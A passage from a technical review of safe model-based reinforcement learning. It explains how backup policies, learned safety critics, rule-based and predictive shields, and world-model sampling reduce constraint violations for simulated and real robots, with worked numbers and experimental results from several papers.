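Wendl and colleagues start from a single conservative policy, the prior policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. It may be slow, as long as it is safe. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy propose each action and uses the prior as a backup policy. At step t it calculates

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. It includes a penalty for model uncertainty, much like CAP's. The agent takes the proposed action if Φ_t is below the limit b. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

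In an example without discounting, the cost limit is 10 and a car has already incurred 4. The new policy proposes driving between two obstacles. The model predicts a further cost of 4, and uncertainty adds 3, so the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. When the car has collected more data and uncertainty adds only 1, the total is 9 and the car may drive between the obstacles.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. Their argument resembles the one for SafeMPC. Each accepted action leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish the episode. Because the rule depends on what the prior policy would do from the current state, the agent can also visit states that the prior policy would never reach by itself.

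The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the rule would call the prior policy. The agent's last reward is then a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned from there, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can safely do better itself. This makes the training problem unconstrained, so it doesn't need a multiplier that could oscillate. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high on a cart-pole and a simulated race car, because the agent got no signal during training that it was triggering the prior.

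SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while it works on its task. ActSafe, by contrast, has an exploration phase in which it can perform very badly. If the dynamics are smooth enough, SOOPER's average shortfall from the best safe policy provably shrinks as episodes accumulate.

### From simulation to a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with altered physics, such as different friction or a different pole length, and then let SOOPER continue training in the correct simulation. In all five tasks, which included a walking humanoid, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Its reward matched or beat that of every competitor that also stayed within the limit. The team ran each task five times and estimated costs from batches of 128 episodes.

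The prior policy sped up learning as well as preventing accidents. In one test, the Point robot had to find a goal half the usual size. A version that braked in dangerous situations met the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose prior could already drive to a larger goal. Agents that learned their policy from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes.

The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. It had to drive to a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving the arena. The safety cost of a collision increased with speed, unlike in Safety Gym. The prior policy came from a simulator based on simple physics, and the real car had delays in its controls and position measurements.

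Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout. In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy while satisfying the constraint.

The car experiment is much stronger evidence than a simulation because the car had to cope with errors that nobody had programmed. However, it used only one car and one arrangement of obstacles. The published curves show the mean cost over the five runs, which can be within the limit even if one run exceeds it.

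### Which assumptions can be checked?

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER require smooth dynamics and costs, calibrated uncertainty, and a safe policy to start from. Both proofs assume that a small movement changes the cost by only a small amount. This is easy to check for a hand-written cost, and the usual ones violate it. In Safety Gym the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, and the race car's cost jumps when the car touches a tyre. A designer could fix this by letting the cost rise gradually near the edge.

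The smoothness of the dynamics is harder to establish. One can calculate a limit on how steeply a neural network's output changes with its input, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for their policy, but the real dynamics may change more sharply than the network does. For example, a robot that drives into a pillar stops almost instantly. A network that has smoothed over the collision will mispredict the robot's motion there, where safety matters most.

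Calibration is the hardest assumption to verify. The proofs assume that the true next state is within the stated bounds for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Held-out data can show that the bounds are too narrow, but not that they are wide enough everywhere. Gaussian processes don't remove this difficulty, because their bounds depend on the designer knowing in advance how complex the true dynamics can be.

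For neural networks, SOOPER uses the disagreement within an ensemble. Wendl and colleagues found it reliable in their experiments, but they also had to choose how much weight to give it. On the cart-pole, larger weights made the agent meet its limit more consistently. The weight in the proof is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where d is the number of state variables and C̄ is at least the highest possible cost of a step. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost of a step whose real cost can't exceed 1. An agent with that weight would hand over to the prior policy almost all the time, so a usable weight has to come from experiments and not from the theorem.

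The assumption that the starting policy is safe is the easiest to test, because someone can run the policy under supervision before learning begins. About 300 episodes without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, that it has an accident in fewer than 1% of episodes. SOOPER's prior policies also kept the average safety cost within the limit in all the simulated tasks under conditions they hadn't trained for, with random disturbances of up to 0.25 on controls that range from −1 to 1.

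However, such trials begin where the robot normally starts, and SOOPER may switch to the prior policy in the middle of a manoeuvre that the prior would never have begun. A prior that drives slowly and safely from a standstill may not be able to control a car that is already sliding towards a tyre. Testing the prior from those states too would require knowing which states the new policy will reach, and that policy changes after every episode.

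## What does a learned safety critic add?

A safety critic is a network that learns to estimate, from the current state and usually a proposed action, whether failure lies ahead. It can predict failures beyond the planner's horizon without simulating the steps that lead to them. For example, a car may already be unable to stop before it hits a wall, yet incur no cost within the horizon because the crash comes later.

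### Total cost or worst moment

A cost critic, like SafeDreamer's, estimates the total cost still to come. Training moves each estimate towards the cost of the present step plus the discounted estimate for the next one:

$$Q^C(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^C(s',a')\big].$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there.

A worst-moment critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure at the most dangerous point ahead. It uses a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when the robot has failed. The update is

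$$V(s)\;\leftarrow\;\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_{a}V(s')\Big\}.$$

The minimum takes the lower of the present margin and the lowest future margin. The maximum assumes that the robot does its best to avoid failure from now on. If V(s) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. Control engineers call this analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust form, which also assumes that disturbances, such as gusts of wind, always push in the most harmful direction.

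The two critics can favour different routes. Suppose a robot has to pass through a forbidden zone. The left route takes it 1 cm inside for two steps, and the right route takes it 8 cm inside for one step. Each step in the zone costs 1, with no discounting, and the robot takes the route its critic rates better.

| State | Margin ℓ | Cost c | Total cost ahead | Worst moment ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
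| Start | 5 cm | 0 | 1 | −1 cm |
| Left, first step | −1 cm | 1 | 2 | −1 cm |
| Left, second step | −1 cm | 1 | 1 | −1 cm |
| Right | −8 cm | 1 | 1 | −8 cm |

The robot goes right with the cost critic, because a total of 1 is lower than 2, but left with the worst-moment critic, because −1 cm is better than −8 cm. If the cost were proportional to depth, the robot would go left with the cost critic too, since the totals would be 2 for the left route and 8 for the right. But if the left route clipped the edge for nine steps, its total would be 9, and the robot would go right again with the cost critic.

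Summing costs over time suits harm that builds up, such as wear, and fits the limit in a CMDP. When a failure must not happen even once, the worst moment is a better measure. For example, an unavoidable crash that costs 1 is acceptable under a cost limit of 25, but it makes the worst-moment value V negative.

The critics also differ in which future actions they consider. A cost critic estimates the cost of following a particular policy, while V depends on whether the robot could still avoid failure. If a reckless driver is 100 m from the wall and isn't going to brake, the expected cost is high, but V is still positive because braking would work. A safety filter can therefore use V to let the driver continue and intervene only when the last chance to stop is near.

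### Predicting the probability of failure

Early safety critics did without a world model. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to estimate the probability of failure:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

I(s) is 1 if the robot has failed, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first failure, so this cost can occur only once. Without discounting, the cost critic therefore estimates the probability that the robot fails at some point.

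SQRL first trains the agent and the safety critic on an easy task where failures are tolerable. The agent then learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. The agent samples several actions, discards those the critic rates above a risk threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Choosing training data for the critic is difficult. The critic needs examples of failure, but if the data include the agent's reckless early behaviour, it can judge even a cautious action dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on episodes in which it was already screening the agent's actions.

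The experiments with SQRL were run in simulation. A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 m/s fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to run at 0.4 m/s with the critic, and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava 1% of the time. It went around the pits with a risk threshold of 0.05 and took the shortcut between them with a threshold of 0.2. With SQRL, a robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but an agent without the critic was better at turning it.

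Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the threshold throughout the second task if the critic is exact and the first task covered every state and action the agent meets in the second. The coverage assumption is likely to fail when the second task is harder.

### Training a policy to escape

Screening doesn't help if the agent never proposes a safe action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) therefore trains a separate policy, the recovery policy, solely to reduce the estimated risk. It takes over when the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The task policy can then pursue reward alone. It still has to learn what happens when it proposes something dangerous, so its training data are relabelled to pair the action it proposed with the result of the recovery policy's action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely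 completed its task.

In Recovery RL, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the agent acts. People produced these violations on purpose, for instance by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was about three times as high over three runs.

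The ratio of successes to violations favours cautious agents because the researchers added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1. Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, in all but one of the simulated tasks, so its advantage didn't come from inactivity.

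Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when violations occurred. In a task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, the policy was in control for 95–98% of violations, so either the critic had triggered it too late or it had failed to escape. On the surgical robot, the policy was in control for none of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

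Discounting is one reason a warning can come late. In the maze task, γ was 0.5 and the risk threshold was 0.15. An inevitable collision two steps away had an estimated risk of 0.25, but one three steps away had a risk of 0.125, which was below the threshold. In the other tasks, the distance at which an inevitable collision first fell below the threshold ranged from four to nine steps, depending on the settings. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the estimated risk spreads so widely that safe and dangerous states become hard to tell apart.

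### Why critics make mistakes

A critic has few failures to learn from. In the block-lifting task, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps involved a violation, even though people collected the data to show violations. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that worst-moment critics also need many samples, which is a problem if a robot has to be safe while it collects them.

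Each estimate is also trained on other estimates. When a car slides towards a wall for ten steps, only the last step's training target includes the crash. The target for the step before depends on the critic's estimate for the last step, and so on back to the start of the slide. Information about the crash reaches earlier states only through these estimates, so an error in one affects the estimates for the states before it.

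Taking the maximum over actions in the worst-moment update makes the critic's errors more dangerous. For example, if a robot has five possible actions, each may lead to a true worst moment of −0.2. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the highest of the five estimates will average about 0.15, so a state from which failure is certain looks safe. A planner that chooses the best of many imperfect predictions has the same problem. Thananjeyan and colleagues guarded against underestimating risk by training two critics and using the higher estimate.

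### The case for overestimating danger

A critic that overestimates risk causes unnecessary interventions, while one that underestimates it causes accidents. Accidents are usually worse, so it can make sense to bias the critic towards caution.

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 980 have a true risk of 0.05 and 20 have a true risk of 0.3. The critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent rejects any action with an estimated risk above 0.2. It will accept about 3 of the dangerous actions and reject about 65 of the safe ones. If the critic adds 0.1 to every estimate, the agent will accept about one dangerous action in every two such batches, but it will reject about 300 safe ones in each batch.

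Adding the same amount to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead raise the estimates for actions that the current policy favours but the data rarely include. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

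where D is the recorded data, y is the usual training target and α sets the strength of the bias. If the critic could store a separate value for every state and action, the solution would be

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{d(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where d is the share of the data in which the agent took action a in state s. With α at 0.05, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up 10% of the data gets an extra 0.20. An action with these shares reversed gets 0.04 less. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's actions, but not for every action.

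Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs, with four runs each. The method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with comparable or better reward. A stricter limit on failures reduced them further but slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed quite often at first because it learned what was dangerous only from its own failures. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

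The paper also proves a bound on the probability of failure, but the bound gives little assurance at the settings used in the experiments, so the evidence for the method is experimental. In the worst case, the bound requires the critic to overestimate by about 28, but the critic's estimates can't exceed 1.

Too strong a bias could also stop the robot, since the agent redraws its action until one passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the agent to 100 attempts, after which it takes the least risky action. In their tests, results were nearly the same for bias strengths α from 0.05 to 5. A false alarm can also persist, because an agent that always rejects an action never collects the data that would show the action to be safe.

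### Learning the worst moment in imagination

These early methods learned about danger from failures in the environment or in recordings. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents LatentSafe, which trains a worst-moment critic inside a world model. The world model still needs recorded failures to learn to predict them, but training the critic causes no further failures.

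People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns from these labels to compute a margin from the latent state that is positive for safe states and negative for failures. This lets a designer specify failures that are easy to recognise but hard to describe with a formula, such as a spill. The critic then learns from imagined sequences that start from recorded observations, alongside a safety policy trained to keep V as high as possible. Neither the critic nor the safety policy depends on the robot's task, so the same filter can protect different policies or a human operator.

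Calculating V exactly requires a grid of states, which is impractical for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, had shown how to approximate it by reinforcement learning, but the update needs a change to work. Suppose a parked car has a margin of 2 and stays where it is. The undiscounted update is then V ← min(2, V), so a wrong estimate of −5 would never improve. Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor, which in LatentSafe gives

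$$V(z)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term moves the parked car's estimate slightly closer to 2 at every update. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that this form has a single solution, which approaches the undiscounted solution as γ approaches 1.

The discount also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps away, when it drops to −1. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, this is positive when the failure is 69 or more steps away, so the state looks safe even though failure is certain. A filter that intervened below 0.4 instead of zero, as LatentSafe's did in simulation, would detect the failure from up to 119 steps away. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted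 update that keeps the original boundary between safe and unsafe states.

### Comparison with an exact solution

Nakamura and colleagues first used a problem small enough to solve exactly. A simulated car moving at a constant 1 m/s had to avoid a round obstacle by steering. LatentSafe received camera images and the car's heading. A comparison critic learned by the same method from the car's true position, dynamics and margin.

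LatentSafe's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact solution could avoid it, and the comparison policy did so from 246. LatentSafe's critic misjudged about 1% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the comparison critic, but it rejected more of the safe ones. Learning from images therefore reduced accuracy only a little here. But the world model was trained on 2,000 random drives around a single obstacle, which is far better coverage than a robot in a home is likely to have.

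A harder simulated task required a robot arm to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe sequence, the worst-moment critic flagged the failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier flagged it only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained an SQRL-style critic with the same world model and classifier. Each method filtered the same Dreamer policy in 50 trials.

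| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot had almost as many accidents with LatentSafe (10) as with the stricter SQRL filter (11), but it could still do its job with LatentSafe. This is good evidence that LatentSafe's critic interfered less, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. LatentSafe's critic used a different update and also learned from a graded margin, while the SQRL critic learned only whether a failure had occurred. The drop from 18 accidents with no filter to 10 with LatentSafe is less certain because there were so few trials.

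### An open bag of sweets

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. They then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations in which people lifted a sealed bag from the wrong end.

Without a filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With LatentSafe, it spilled them in 4, and only one Skittle fell out in three of those. A good task policy spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed sideways movements and left a safe grasp unchanged.

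The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With one kind, the safety policy took over before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

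## How does a shield stop an unsafe action?

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that fail. The replacement matters as much as the check. With one kind of M&M's, for example, LatentSafe intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The earliest shields in reinforcement learning used a hand-written model to guarantee both the check and the replacement.

### A shield computed from rules

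*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. The rules are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen next, eventually or always.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save energy and has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

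The method treats safety as a game in which the agent opens or closes the valve and an opponent chooses any flow that the model allows. An algorithm finds all the situations from which the opponent could force a violation, and the shield blocks every action that might lead to one of these situations.

Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 93 litres. In the worst case the tank gains 2 litres a second for three seconds and reaches 99, which is allowed. At 94 litres it could reach 100, so the shield keeps the valve closed. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The full game has 602 states, and a computer solved it in less than a second.

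Alshiekh and colleagues proved that an agent with such a shield never breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, whatever its policy. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

These guarantees require the model to include everything the real environment can do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield offers no protection here, because the algorithm counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent.

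The model can leave out anything the rules don't depend on. In the video game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers, which it read from the simulator. With the shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen or surfaced too early, and its score was about the same as without it. A rule against being hit by enemies would have required a model of how the enemies move.

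### Why the backup has to work

For most robots, nobody can list every state in advance, so model-predictive shielding checks only what could happen from the current state. It simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by a backup policy such as braking. If the backup keeps the robot safe in the simulation, the robot may take the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. A statistical version, which Osbert Bastani, Shuo Li and Anton Xu published in 2021, tolerates a small probability of failure.

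The robot in the earlier example travels 0.2 m per step and needs 1.9 m to stop. If it is 2.15 m from a wall, one more step at full speed leaves it 1.95 m away. It could still stop from there, so the shield accepts the step. Another such step would leave it 1.75 m away, which is too close to stop in time, so the shield brakes instead and the robot stops 5 cm from the wall.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can avoid failure from there for a set number of steps and end in a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. If the dynamics have no randomness and the backup's action depends only on the state, using the backup in a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, because the robot continues along the safe path that the shield has already checked.

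The set of recoverable states therefore depends on the backup. If the robot's brakes were half as strong as the model assumed, it would need 3.9 m to stop and would hit the wall even though the shield had intervened when it was supposed to. The backup must also end in a safe state. Stopping is a good choice in a warehouse, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may still be hit.

### Planning a way back

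A fixed backup can make a shield too cautious, because a robot that can't stop in time may still be able to steer around the wall. A predictive safety filter looks for a new escape plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, pose this as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L-u_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad x_N\in S.$$

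Here u_L is the action the agent proposes, X is the set of safe states, and S is a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. If a safe plan can begin with u_L, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise it uses the action closest to u_L that can begin a safe plan. If it finds no safe plan, it follows the rest of the previous plan into S, as Koller and colleagues' SafeMPC does. Unlike SafeMPC, the filter needs no information about the task, so it can protect any policy or even a human driver.

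To allow for model error, the filter tightens the constraints a little more at each planned step. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability if the model is accurate enough and the filter can find a plan at the start.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The agent had to swing it upright, to 180°, without passing 185°. Every 20-step plan had to end with the pendulum hanging nearly still, within 30° of the lowest point. The tightening reduced that range to about 19°. The agent learned the task in eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. This experiment shows that the filter can work, but they chose the amount of tightening by simulation, so it doesn't show that the theorem supplies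 usable settings.

In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), the same researchers warn that even small departures from the assumed model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softer constraints, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built a filter around an ensemble of neural networks. Their filter, UPSi, stays out of places where the networks disagree too much. For each state variable, it calculates

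$$G=\frac{\text{variance from noise}}{\text{variance from noise}+\text{variance from disagreement}},$$

and it requires the average of G to stay above a threshold throughout the plan. With a noise variance of 4 and a disagreement variance of 1, G is 0.8. If the disagreement rises to 12, G falls to 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 would rule the plan out. Because G is a ratio, the filter tolerates more disagreement where there is more noise. With a noise variance of 36, the same disagreement of 12 would pass.

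UPSi had fewer violations during training than an earlier neural-network filter on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone, with eight runs each. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone. UPSi's return was about as high as that of an agent without a filter. The tested version left out several safety margins that the proof requires, so the evidence for it is experimental. Frauenknecht and colleagues also name slow optimisation as a limitation and have not yet tried the filter on a real robot.

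### Sampling futures in a world model

Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) replaces the search for a plan with random sampling. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost model, safety critics and a backup policy to DreamerV3. The backup policy learns inside the world model to minimise cost and ignores reward. Before each action, the shield does the following:

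1. It simulates the proposed action and then lets the task policy continue, for 15 steps in total. It does this 512 times.
2. It adds up the predicted costs of each simulated future. The critics estimate what happens after the fifteenth step, which extends the check to 30 steps.
3. It calculates the share of futures without a violation. If the share is high enough, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

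Goodall and Belardinelli also worked out how many futures the shield needs to sample. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, the number of samples m must satisfy

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\quad\text{(true dynamics)},\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\quad\text{(learned model)}.$$

The shield needs four times as many samples with a learned model because half of ε has to cover the model's own errors. For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.05, it needs 228 samples with the true dynamics and 911 with a learned model. The 512 samples used in the experiments would reduce δ to about 0.0005 with the true dynamics, but with a learned model the bound only guarantees a δ of about 0.25. The actual chance of a large error may be much lower, since the bound covers the worst case.

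The second formula also requires an accurate model. Over 30 steps, the model's next-state probabilities must be within 0.09/30, or 0.003, of the true ones in every state. If a robot slips 1% of the time and the model predicts 1.4%, the error is 0.004 and the condition fails, no matter how many samples are drawn.

The experiments allowed a 10% chance of a violation within 30 steps. To leave room for an estimation error of 0.09, the shield accepted an action only if at least 99% of the simulated futures were safe, which means at most 5 unsafe ones out of 512. Even when the model is right, this shield rejects an action with a true risk of 2%, well below the limit, about 94% of the time.

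Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, with one run of ten million steps per game. The table shows the total violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with Lagrangian | AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
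| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, from 21% fewer than DreamerV3 in Enduro to 97% fewer in Kung-Fu Master. Its best scores were similar or higher, probably because avoiding damage also helps a player win. With only one run per game, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The remaining violations could have occurred even if the shield worked as designed. A 10% risk in every 30 steps would allow violations in about 33,000 such stretches over ten million steps. The learned backup was also unreliable early on because it was trained from scratch along with everything else.

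### When the shield and the policy disagree

Safety and reward conflict more often in Safety Gym. When the shortest route to a goal runs through a hazard, the task policy keeps proposing to drive forward and the shield keeps braking. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) suspected that this conflict caused the original AMBS's very uneven returns there, so they added a penalty for predicted cost to the task policy's training.

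The table compares five-run averages for this version and for DreamerV3 trained with an augmented Lagrangian. The harder Point task ran for 1.5 million frames and the others for one million.

| Task | Violations, AMBS | Violations, Lagrangian | Return, AMBS | Return, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal, easier level | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point, Goal, harder level | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
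| Car, Goal | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

AMBS had 43–63% fewer violations but learned more slowly. Some of the reduction may come from the penalty rather than the shield, because the penalty also changes which actions the policy proposes. In a longer run of ten million frames, the policy with the simple penalty became unstable. Two other versions, which also reduced how much reward from unsafe behaviour influenced training, were more stable.

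Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways for the policy to learn from a rejected action. One is to punish the agent for proposing it, and the other is to give the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to remain active after training.

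*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each rejected action a value of zero. The policy can then unlearn a dangerous action that earned a high reward when the shield once let it through. The convergence proof requires non-negative rewards, since otherwise a rejected action could have a higher value than a safe one.

RECREG also has the shield simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy, as in model-predictive shielding, whereas AMBS simulates the task policy. AMBS may therefore intervene because the task policy would act unsafely ten steps later, even when the backup could still have taken over in time. It also doesn't check whether the backup can avoid the danger.

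Each step in RECREG has a small risk allowance, and the allowances add up to the total risk that the designer accepts. If the backup is safe enough at the start and the shield measures risk correctly, the total stays within that limit for any task policy. But the allowances can be very small. For example, a 5% limit divided equally over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step. One unsafe future in 512 would give an estimated risk about 40 times that, and even 512 safe futures would be too few to confirm that the risk was low enough. Goodall and Belardinelli describe less cautious ways to divide the risk, and note that the guarantee no longer holds if the designer treats the allowance as a setting to tune.

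A version of DreamerV3 was tested on Seaquest with a rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five runs, it earned more reward than AMBS and a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3, with a low violation rate. It did the same under a second set of rules, but even an agent without constraints had few violations of those, because playing well largely meant following them.

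### A shield or a constraint in the planner?

A shield can protect a policy that is already trained, whereas a constraint inside a planner affects only that planner's plans. The shield's check is also easier than the planner's task, because it only has to find one safe continuation, not the best one.

When the direct route is unsafe, a planner can do better than a shield because it compares whole routes and can give up some reward now to go around an obstacle. A shield that only brakes leaves the robot in front of the obstacle. A predictive safety filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, even if a different safe action would lead to the goal. SOOPER avoids some of this stalling by training its policy to anticipate when the backup will take over.

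## How far do violations fall when studies are compared?

Planners, trained policies, critics and shields have all reduced accidents in experiments. The size of the reduction is hard to generalize because nearly every study used its own tasks, sensors and cost limit. The clearest figures come from comparing a constrained agent with an unconstrained one in the same study.

Latyshev and colleagues, who reran SafeDreamer, made such a comparison for their own agent, SPOWL. It builds on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model and ignores cost. SPOWL predicts the average reward and cost of following its trained policy, then looks for plans that do at least as well on both, rather than holding plans to a fixed cost limit. If it finds no such plan, it follows the policy.

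After five million training steps, SPOWL's cost per episode was 95% to 99.6% lower than TD-MPC2's on each of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, SPOWL's cost was 1.5, compared with 52.3 for TD-MPC2, and its reward was nearly as high (26.9 compared with 27.5). The reward gap was larger where hazards were denser or moving. SPOWL's reward was half of TD-MPC2's on the harder Goal task and 30% of it on Button. The reduction in accidents during training was smaller, between 57% and 83%. The Doggo robot's final cost was 0.3 per episode, but its cost during training averaged 28.6 per 1,000 steps.

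### Extra information during training

A robot with one camera can't see a hazard behind it, but the simulator it trains in knows where everything is. PIGDreamer, which Dongchi Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses this privileged information in training and does without it afterwards. (SafeDreamer's lead author is a different Huang, though the two teams share a member.)

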